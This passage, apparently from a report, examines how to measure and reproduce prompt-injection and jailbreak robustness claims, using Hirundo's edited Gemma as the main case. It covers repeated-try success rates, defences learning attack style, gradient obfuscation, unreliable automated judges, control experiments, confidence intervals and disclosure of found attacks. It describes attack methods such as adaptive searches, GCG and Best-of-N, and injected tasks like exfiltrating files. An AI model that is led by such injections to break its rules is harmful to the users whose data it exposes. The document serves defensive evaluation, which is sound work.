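| Tries | Measured success | If all tries were independent | If 63% of targets gave way 7.5% of the time and the rest never did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
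| 10 | 33.6 | 38 | 34 |
| 100 | 63 | 99 | 63 |

The last column fits well, but its two numbers were chosen to match the three measurements, so it shows only one possible explanation. If that explanation is roughly right, repeated tries help an attacker a lot against some targets and not at all against others. Scaling up the single-try rate would then overstate the risk from an attacker who makes 100 tries, while quoting that rate alone would greatly understate it.

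Results for the next model, Opus 4.6, also varied with the environment. According to VentureBeat, a single injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted programming environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded.

A long run of failed attacks is evidence only about attacks of the same kind. If 6,000 independent attempts all fail, the success rate for such attempts is probably below 0.05%, but a better attacker may succeed much more often. Willison (2026) wrote that one case with that many failures gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach.

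### Learning the style of an attack

The prompts used to build or train a defence often share features unrelated to their purpose, such as appearing at the end of a document or using the same few phrases. A model can learn to react to those features. It will then do well on a test suite that shares them, but may fail when an attacker makes the same request in a different way.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, found signs of this in StruQ and SecAlign, the two early defences against prompt injection. They gave models two harmless exam questions in one prompt. The Llama 3 model trained with StruQ refused the first question 6% of the time and the second 90% of the time, compared with 0.5% and 4% for the undefended model. A Mistral model trained with SecAlign similarly refused 1.1% of first questions and 89.6% of second ones. It may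 have learned to treat later text as an injection because every injection in its training data came at the end.

The evidence about particular words is weaker. When harmless prompts contained words common in attacks, the undefended Llama model refused 7% of them, the StruQ version 12% and the SecAlign version 16%. The SecAlign version of Mistral refused none. The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 50 percentage points in false refusals, comes from a separate filter and doesn't apply to StruQ or SecAlign, which change the model's weights.

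These experiments measured refusals of harmless text, not missed attacks. They show that the models use the wrong cues, which makes missed attacks likely but doesn't prove that they occur. A direct test would keep the attacker's goal the same and change the position and wording of the attack. A jump in the attack success rate would mean that the defence had learned the style of the original attacks. The Meta SecAlign recipe did well against fixed attacks but not against PISmith, which is consistent with this explanation.

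Public suites make this problem worse because developers can tune their defences to them, deliberately or not. Nasr and colleagues observed that defences with near-zero attack success rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

### Attacks that go stale

Sophos's controls showed that attacks found by searching against one model can stop working after an unrelated change to its weights. The changed model may be just as vulnerable to new attacks.

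Jain and colleagues tested how often successful attacks work again when replayed. They saved the exact inputs from 62 successful runs and sent each sequence three more times to each of the three models. The sequences worked 67.2% of the time against the model they had originally succeeded against, and 11.8% of the time against the other two.

A third of the replays therefore failed even though the attack and the model were the same, presumably because models choose their words partly at random. The same problem could affect any test that begins with attacks that have already succeeded once, as Sophos's test of salting did. Rerunning those attacks on the original model might give a success rate well below 100%, so part of the drop after an edit could be due to chance.

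An edited model is much more like its original than Claude is like Gemini, so old attacks should work more often after an edit than after a change of model. How much more often is hard to predict. In the replay test, attacks developed on GPT-5.4 succeeded in 26 of 36 trials on Gemini, but attacks developed on Gemini succeeded in only 6 of 114 trials on GPT-5.4.

Two comparisons can help show whether old attacks fail because they are stale or because the edited model resists them. Vörös fine-tuned a model without the salting penalty to see how many old attacks failed anyway. Chu, Sun and Weng searched for new attacks on their edited models.

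### Searches that fail for the wrong reason

A search for attacks can also fail because the search method is poor. Researchers learned this from image classifiers, where an attacker changes a picture too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the classifier mislabel it. The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make the wrong label more likely.

Suppose a defence rounds each pixel's brightness to the nearest ten before classifying the picture. Changing a pixel from 52 to 53 then does nothing, since both become 50. The gradient is zero, so it doesn't show an attacker which changes would help. Yet the classifier is as easy to fool as before, and a change from 54 to 56 still reaches it. An attacker can get around the zero gradient by keeping the rounding when classifying the picture but ignoring it when calculating the gradient.

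*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference in 2018, all meant to resist attackers who had the weights. Seven relied on hiding the gradient. Some used steps like the rounding above, some added randomness, and others used calculations so long that the gradient became too small or too large to be useful. The researchers redesigned the attack for each kind and broke six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly. When each of the six was used alone, the classifier's accuracy on attacked images fell to between 0% and 9%.

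The other two defences didn't hide gradients. The better one trained the classifier on new attacks generated during training, and the classifier still labelled 47% of attacked images correctly. So redesigned attacks don't break every defence, but they are a much harder test than a fixed suite.

The paper lists signs that a search for attacks is failing for some reason other than the model's robustness. Attacks without access to the weights may do better than attacks with access, or random guessing may find successful attacks that the gradient search missed. Giving the attacker more freedom may not raise the success rate, or the rate may stay below 100% even when that freedom is unlimited.

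R2D2 and circuit breakers showed the same signs of overstated robustness. GCG mostly failed against R2D2, but a random search that used no gradients succeeded. Circuit breakers at first seemed to withstand even attacks that altered the input's embeddings.

Attacks on language models are hard to find automatically, even when nothing hides the gradient. An attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel's brightness, so the gradient is only a rough guide to which word to try. Rando and colleagues note that automated attacks consistently outperformed people against image classifiers, but people still did better against language models. A weight edit also changes the gradients, so it might accidentally make GCG's search harder without removing the inputs that would break the model.

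Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the 2018 list of warning signs as a test that a defence could pass. They argue that the list doesn't cover every way of hiding a gradient, so a defence can pass and still be weak.

### Judges that miscount

Automated judges sometimes mark harmless responses as harmful and harmful ones as harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automated judges with human labels for 6,642 responses from four models under five kinds of attack. One judge had marked all the responses harmful, but people considered only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges did little better than chance.

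The title is a little exaggerated because the sample excluded every response that the first judge had labeled safe. Many of those would have been plain refusals, which are easy to judge. The result applies to the doubtful cases, but the attack success rate depends on how those are judged.

Counting harmless replies as successful attacks understates a model's robustness, but it can also exaggerate how much an edit helps. Suppose 100 attacks on the original model produce 10 harmful answers and 30 harmless, rambling ones, and the judge counts all 40 as successes. If the edited model refuses those 30 attacks but still gives the same 10 harmful answers, the measured success rate falls from 40% to 10%.

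Judges can also miss successful attacks, especially when a defence changes how a model writes. If a model trained with circuit breakers stops making sense partway through an answer, one judge might label that a failed attack and another a success. *A Coin Flip for Safety* didn't test such defences but warns that garbled output could make judges even less reliable. Judges' mistakes can also hide an improvement, as Llama Guard's seem to have done in Chu and colleagues' test.

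Judging errors can also inflate the measured success of adaptive attacks. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, an attacker who collects 100 replies will get at least one false success about 63% of the time. The study found this problem in Best-of-N, an attack that makes many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false successes and the lowest afterwards. Judging errors could therefore explain some of the gap between fixed and adaptive tests, unless someone checks the successes by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did.

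Using several judges helps less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. Exact rules can replace the judges, but the count then depends on the rule. Jain and colleagues used rules such as whether a forbidden account number appeared in the output, and counted 108 successes in 945 runs. A broader rule, which searched the whole output and also counted forbidden text quoted in a refusal, gave 152. Excluding approvals of code that appeared to have been repaired reduced the original count to 97. The best check on any of these counts is to read a sample of the responses, including some scored as failures.

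### What fixed suites are good for

Fixed suites take little compute and are repeatable. A suite of 251 prompts needs 251 replies, whereas a single GCG search usually takes 256,000 queries. A developer can send the same prompts to a model before and after an edit, and an outsider can do the same later. The test in *Adaptive Adversaries* is less repeatable because its attacker writes new text every time.

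Large suites can also compare many models on equal terms. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) built a benchmark for the models inside AI agents from a collection of 194,331 different attacks written by members of the public. A collection that large covers far more styles than a few researchers could invent, but it can't include attacks that nobody had thought of yet.

A fixed attack suite is especially useful for catching regressions, which are faults that return after a later change. If a company fine-tunes an edited model and the attack success rate on an old suite rises from 2% to 20%, the company learns within minutes that the training damaged the defence, without needing an adaptive attacker.

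A high attack success rate on a fixed suite is evidence of weakness, provided the judge is right about the successes, because one working attack is enough to show that a defence can fail. ROSI's results on WildJailbreak, for example, show that the edited Qwen models remain easy to jailbreak. But a defence that blocks every attack in a suite, however large, may still fail against others.

Developers can also keep the attack methods fixed and let the prompts change. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that Google continuously runs a set of adaptive attack techniques against past, current and future versions of Gemini. Each version faces attacks developed against it, and Google can still compare versions.

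## How should a company's figure be reproduced?

Hirundo's figure for Gemma 4 is a good candidate for an outside check because both sets of weights and the attack suite are public. Rerunning the suite would be fairly quick, but it would take more work to find out whether the edit caused the improvement and whether new attacks get past it.

Official guidance covers only part of reproducing a company's figure. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes a draft guide, released in January 2026, to choosing automated benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI testing bodies, leaves out red-team testing, in which testers probe a system for weaknesses, and says that agent tests need further guidance. For guidance on adaptive attacks, testers have to rely mainly on research papers.

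### Rerunning the company's own test

The tester should download both models from their publishers and record the exact revision of every file, since a company can change the files after announcing a result. On the page for one of Hirundo's earlier edits, *gpt-oss-20b-prompt-injection-reduced*, the chat template is newer than the weights. A chat template puts role tags around each part of the input, so the same weights might resist injections better or worse with a different template.

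Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones gives the edit, ΔW. This would show which layers Hirundo changed and by how much. It might also show that the edit has a simple mathematical form, as Astra's edit to Qwen did. If almost every weight changed slightly, the method may be closer to fine-tuning than to a targeted edit.

*CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) describes a test suite that includes prompt injection. Each prompt injection case has a system prompt containing a rule, an input that tries to get the model to break the rule, and a question about the reply for a judge model to answer. For instance, the rule might be to keep a password secret, and the question would be whether the reply reveals it. The cases cover 15 attack techniques and include direct and indirect injections.

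Meta's instructions for running the suite let the tester choose the judge. The software reports separate success rates for each technique and for direct and indirect injections, so a rerun could show how well the edited Gemma resists planted instructions. Hirundo's single overall rate doesn't show this.

It makes sense to start with the unedited model. Hirundo's figures imply that 47 of the 251 prompts worked on it, while Forg3t Protocol counted 32. Until someone explains that gap, it's hard to choose a baseline for the edited model. The tester should ask Hirundo which judge and system prompt it used, whether the model reasoned before answering, how long its replies could be and how many times each prompt ran. If Hirundo doesn't answer, the tester can try several plausible settings and publish all the results.

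*Inspect Evals*, a public collection of tests that the UK's AI Security Institute built with two other organisations, includes another implementation of the same suite. Running both versions would show whether the result depends on the software.

The number of tries matters most when the model's replies are random. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 undisguised requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies unusually varied. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. The researchers point out that some of the requests weren't really harmful, but the same thing could happen with any suite. A test that counts the best of 50 tries on the original model but only one try on the edited model would make a useless edit look good.

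### Trying new attacks

Bhatt and colleagues deliberately left out multi-turn attacks, attacks revised after failing, and attacks generated by an optimiser. A good score on their suite therefore gives no direct evidence about these attacks, and a tester should add them.

The b3 benchmark from *Breaking Agent Backbones* could serve as a second suite. Lakera's *The Enterprise Playbook for Agentic AI Security* explains how to replay its attacks with *Inspect Evals*. But b3 is public too, so Hirundo would have to confirm that it didn't use those attacks when building the edit. Attacks written after Hirundo posted the weights avoid this problem. NIST launched a testing programme in July 2026 that similarly keeps test data hidden from developers, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The programme will start with models that process images as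 well as text.

Independent testers should then adapt their attacks to the edit. They should know how the edit works and have both sets of weights. They should search for attacks from scratch on each model, with the same number of queries and computing power. Human testers need equal time on both models. Because they learn as they go, half should start with the original model and half with the edited one.

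The published budget should state how many tries the testers made at each goal, how much computing or human time they used, and whether they could see the weights, the token probabilities or only the replies. Success rates after 1, 10, 100 and 800 tries would be more useful than a single final rate, because they would show whether the edit makes attacks impossible or only slower.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a mathematical reason for attacking the base model as well. Suppose a type of attack succeeds with probability q₁ against a vulnerable model and q₀ against a resistant one. If n independent attempts all fail, the likelihood of that result for a vulnerable model, divided by its likelihood for a resistant one, is

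Λ = [(1 − q₁) ÷ (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one failed attempt gives a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or 1/9, so the failure is nine times as likely if the model is resistant as if it is not. If q₀ is 0.85 instead, the ratio is only 2/3, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence of resistance than one failure when q₀ is 0.1. Kaur chose these numbers as illustrations.

Attacks on the original Gemma give an estimate of q₁. If the testers rarely succeed against the original, their failure against the edited model is very weak evidence that the edit works.

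### Comparisons that isolate the edit

A fall in the attack success rate could have causes other than the one the company gives. Running three control versions of the model through the same tests would help to separate these causes.

| Control | How to make it | What it would mean if it did as well as the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | Train the original model on the data used to build the edit | The data probably matters more than the editing method |
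| Random edit | Change as many weights in the same layers by the same amount, with random values | Almost any disturbance breaks these attacks |
| System prompt alone | Tell the original model to keep its rules and ignore planted instructions | A cheaper defence works as well |

In Vörös's salting experiments, ordinary fine-tuning stopped around half of his old jailbreaks, which is why the fine-tuning control matters. Nobody can run the exact control unless Hirundo releases its data. Without that data, a tester could fine-tune on similar public data, but a difference in results might then come from the data rather than the weight edit.

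The Hugging Face page *vanilla gemma4 e2b s1k* describes a matched control. Its developer trained a small Gemma model with the same recipe as two defended versions, one of which uses ASIDE's rotation of the data, but without the defences. Attacks that forged the model's reasoning succeeded about 17% of the time against the control and never against the defended versions. The developer repeated the training from three random starting points, which helps to rule out a lucky run. However, the test had only 50 attacks, so the true success rate against the defended versions could still be several per cent.

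A single random edit might happen to be unusually harmful or harmless, so a tester could make ten and report the range. It would also help to match the random edits to the real one by how much they disturb the activations on ordinary text, since a random weight change of the same size may affect the model's behavior much less. The controls also need over-refusal tests, on which ASGuard's random-head version did worse than the real one.

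The prompt control needs to be tested against adaptive attacks as well as the fixed suite. Nasr and colleagues tested two prompt defences, one that marks trusted text and one that repeats the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a search adapted to the defences succeeded more than 95% of the time. A few sentences of instructions could therefore match or beat 4.78% on some fixed suites. An edit would be more valuable than a prompt if it resisted adaptive attacks better.

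### Testing what the edit has damaged

A tester can run both models on the seven benchmarks that Hirundo named and publish the scores. The tester should decide beforehand how large a loss would matter, say two percentage points, and ask enough questions to detect it, because a loss of that size can go undetected on a small benchmark.

Over-refusal needs its own test, and Meta's suite includes a set of harmless cybersecurity requests that sound malicious. Bhatt and colleagues found that most of the models they tested did reasonably well on these requests, but one refused 70%. Forg3t Protocol reports that both the original Gemma and its edited version passed all 750 of these prompts. Hirundo could publish its model's result on the same prompts.

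Those prompts concern only cybersecurity. An edit against injection could do other kinds of damage, such as making the model ignore an instruction in an email that the user has asked it to follow. Agent tasks can reveal such damage, and NIST has published a version of the AgentDojo benchmark, *agentdojo inspect*, that works with the UK institute's testing software. A tester should report how many tasks each model completes with and without an attack. The tester should also add some tasks, like those in AgentDyn, in which the agent has to act on instructions it finds in its data.

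Gemma 4 E4B is a small model, so it might fail an injected task in the agent test because the task is too hard for it, and the test would count that as a successful defence. The tester can check for this by giving the model the same task as a request from the user. If the model can't do it then either, an attack using that task doesn't measure security.

### Checking the judge against people

At success rates as low as Hirundo's, the choice of judge can change the result by a factor of two or more. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran eight automated judges from published research on the same 1,040 replies to GCG attacks, half from Llama 2 and half from Llama 3. A person found that 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% on Llama 3 had succeeded. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% across the two models.

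Which model looked safer depended on the judge. One judge gave attack success rates of 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3, while another gave 3.5% and 7.7%. The first missed many replies containing misinformation, and the second counted some refusals as successful attacks, mostly because they mentioned bombs or weapons. A third judge scored replies from 1 to 5, and changing its cut-off lowered its overall success rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

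All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, nearly all of which were failed attacks. The other 112 included 39 of the 48 attacks that the person had counted as successful. In a large test, people could therefore focus on the replies the judges disagree on and read a random sample of the rest. With only 251 prompts and two models, they could read all 502 replies. At least two people should label the replies, without knowing which model wrote each one. Wan and colleagues had only one labeller and acknowledge that another might have disagreed.

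The judge's mistakes can be included in the calculation. Let a be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge catches, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

ta + f(1 − a)

Suppose a judge detects 90% of successful attacks and wrongly labels 2% of failed ones as successful. A measured success rate of 4.78% then implies a true rate of about 3.2%, and a measured rate of 18.7% implies about 19.0%. The edit would therefore have reduced the success rate by 83% instead of 74%.

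The values of t and f need separate estimates for each model, since an edit may change how a model writes. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. The expected measured success rate is still 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them.

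Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 papers on red-teaming and found that only five had developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They recommend stating the definition, checking the judge against human labels, and reporting the judge's prompt, version and cut-off. They also suggest using more than one judge when comparing models.

### Calculating the uncertainty

Even with a perfect judge, a success rate from a few hundred attacks is only an estimate. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible true rates. If p is the measured rate and n the number of independent trials, the 95% interval is

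[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 24 successes in 500 trials, p is 0.048. The formula gives 0.0514 ± 0.0190, or about 3.2% to 7.0%. The first two rows below use the counts that probably lie behind Hirundo's percentages.

| Successes | Trials | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (original Gemma) | 251 | 18.7% | 14.4% to 24.0% |
| 12 (edited Gemma) | 251 | 4.8% | 2.8% to 8.2% |
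| 24 | 500 | 4.8% | 3.2% to 7.0% |
| 96 | 2,000 | 4.8% | 3.9% to 5.8% |

The intervals for the original and edited Gemma don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. But 251 prompts are far too few to justify reporting the edited model's rate to two decimal places, as 4.78%.

Both models receive the same prompts, so a tester can also compare their results prompt by prompt. The counts imply a net change of 35. Perhaps the edit stopped 38 prompts from working and made three others work. If the edit had no effect and each of those 41 changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least that uneven would happen about once in a hundred million tests. The three new failures, which don't show up in the overall rate, would be worth studying.

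The calculation is different when no attack succeeds. The 95% upper bound on the true rate is then

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3 ÷ n. For the 720 runs without a success in Anthropic's commissioned test, it gives about 0.4%. But those runs covered only 72 scenarios. If a scenario that fails once nearly always fails again, there are really only 72 independent trials, and the bound is about 4%.

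The appropriate bound depends on the question. NIST's *New Report* on evaluation statistics, from February 2026, distinguishes a model's performance on a benchmark's own items from its performance on the wider population of similar items. Repeating the 72 scenarios gives a better estimate for those scenarios. Estimating performance on other attacks requires more scenarios, and the uncertainty is larger. Even the 4% bound holds only for attacks like those 72. Similarly, 800 tries at one agent task don't count as 800 independent trials.

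Measuring very rare failures takes a very large test suite. By Kaur's formula, if none of a suite's 251 attacks succeeded, that result would be about 3.5 times as likely at a true success rate of 0.5% as at 1%. It would be only 1.13 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it would barely help distinguish those two rates. Kaur concludes that ordinary benchmarks are adequate for common failures but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

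### What a fully open model allows

Outsiders who have the edited weights can measure what an edit does, but they may need the data used to make it to find out why it works. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes almost everything used to make its Olmo models, including the training data, the recipes and copies of the model saved at different stages. In September 2026 Ai2 described how Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, used this material to trace a safety problem to individual training examples.

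The problem arose in preference training, which, like Meta SecAlign's training, uses pairs of good and bad answers. Preference training improved Olmo's general performance but made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, such as requests for dangerous instructions as part of a story. Goodfire had seen a similar change in an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. According to Goodfire's *Probe based data attribution*, that model refused certain harmful requests with added formatting instructions before preference training and complied with them afterwards.

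Goodfire traced part of the newer problem to pairs in which the favoured answer helped with a harmful request and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire's *Predictive data debugging* reports that retraining the model on repaired data improved both safety and general performance. Retraining is the important step because it tests whether the suspect examples cause the behaviour.

The approach may not work for every behaviour. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* used several methods to find the Olmo training examples that seemed responsible for particular behaviours, then retrained the model without them and compared the results with removing examples at random. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained on only a narrow slice of the data. Refusal was the main exception, which is encouraging for research on jailbreaks.

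If Hirundo released its data and editing code, an outsider could do a similar experiment by rebuilding the edit without CyberSecEval prompts and running the suite again. If the success rate stayed near 4.78%, that would largely settle whether Hirundo had fitted the edit to its own test.

### When the weights are closed

Outsiders without access to a model's weights can still attack it and count how many attacks work, but they can't tell how much of its resistance comes from the weights. Bhatt and colleagues made this point about GPT-4, which may have had extra safeguards around it when they compared it with open models.

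A company can help by giving testers access to the original and edited models, with filters switched off and labels that don't reveal which is which. Both models need to stay unchanged during the test. The testers should choose the attacks and keep them private until the test is over, as Trajectory Labs did in its test for Anthropic. They also need permission to make thousands of attempts, since the company might otherwise suspend their accounts.

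The company could run the random-edit and fine-tuning controls itself and let testers attack them under the same neutral labels. Testers could use the company's computers to run attacks that need gradients. If the company allows none of this, outsiders can check only how the whole product behaves, and they should say so when they report the result.

### Handling successful attacks

A thorough reproduction will probably find attacks that work, and publishing them in full could help people misuse the model. Before publishing, the testers should send the attacks privately to the company that made the edit and agree on a publication date. If the attacks also work on the original Gemma, the testers should send them to Google too.

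A company that runs its own model can give all its customers a corrected version at once, but people who have downloaded open weights may keep using the old copy for years. The case for withholding working attacks is therefore stronger for open-weight models, even after a fix.

To judge a defence, readers need to know the type of attack, the access it required, how many tries it took and how often it succeeded, but they don't need its exact text. Other researchers need more detail to check the result. Wan and colleagues plan to release their models' replies, the judges' decisions and the human labels for research use, with a warning about harmful content. The attacks they studied were already public. Newly found attacks call for more caution, so testers could share them only with researchers who agree to keep them private.

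Whether to publish an attack also depends on how much harm it can do. Some cases in Meta's suite only get a chatbot to break a minor rule, such as one to discuss only schoolwork, and publishing a few of those does little damage. Publishing an attack that makes an agent send someone's files to a stranger could do more. The testers should also withhold some successful attacks from the company and try them on the corrected model, to find out whether the company has fixed the weakness or only blocked the examples it received.
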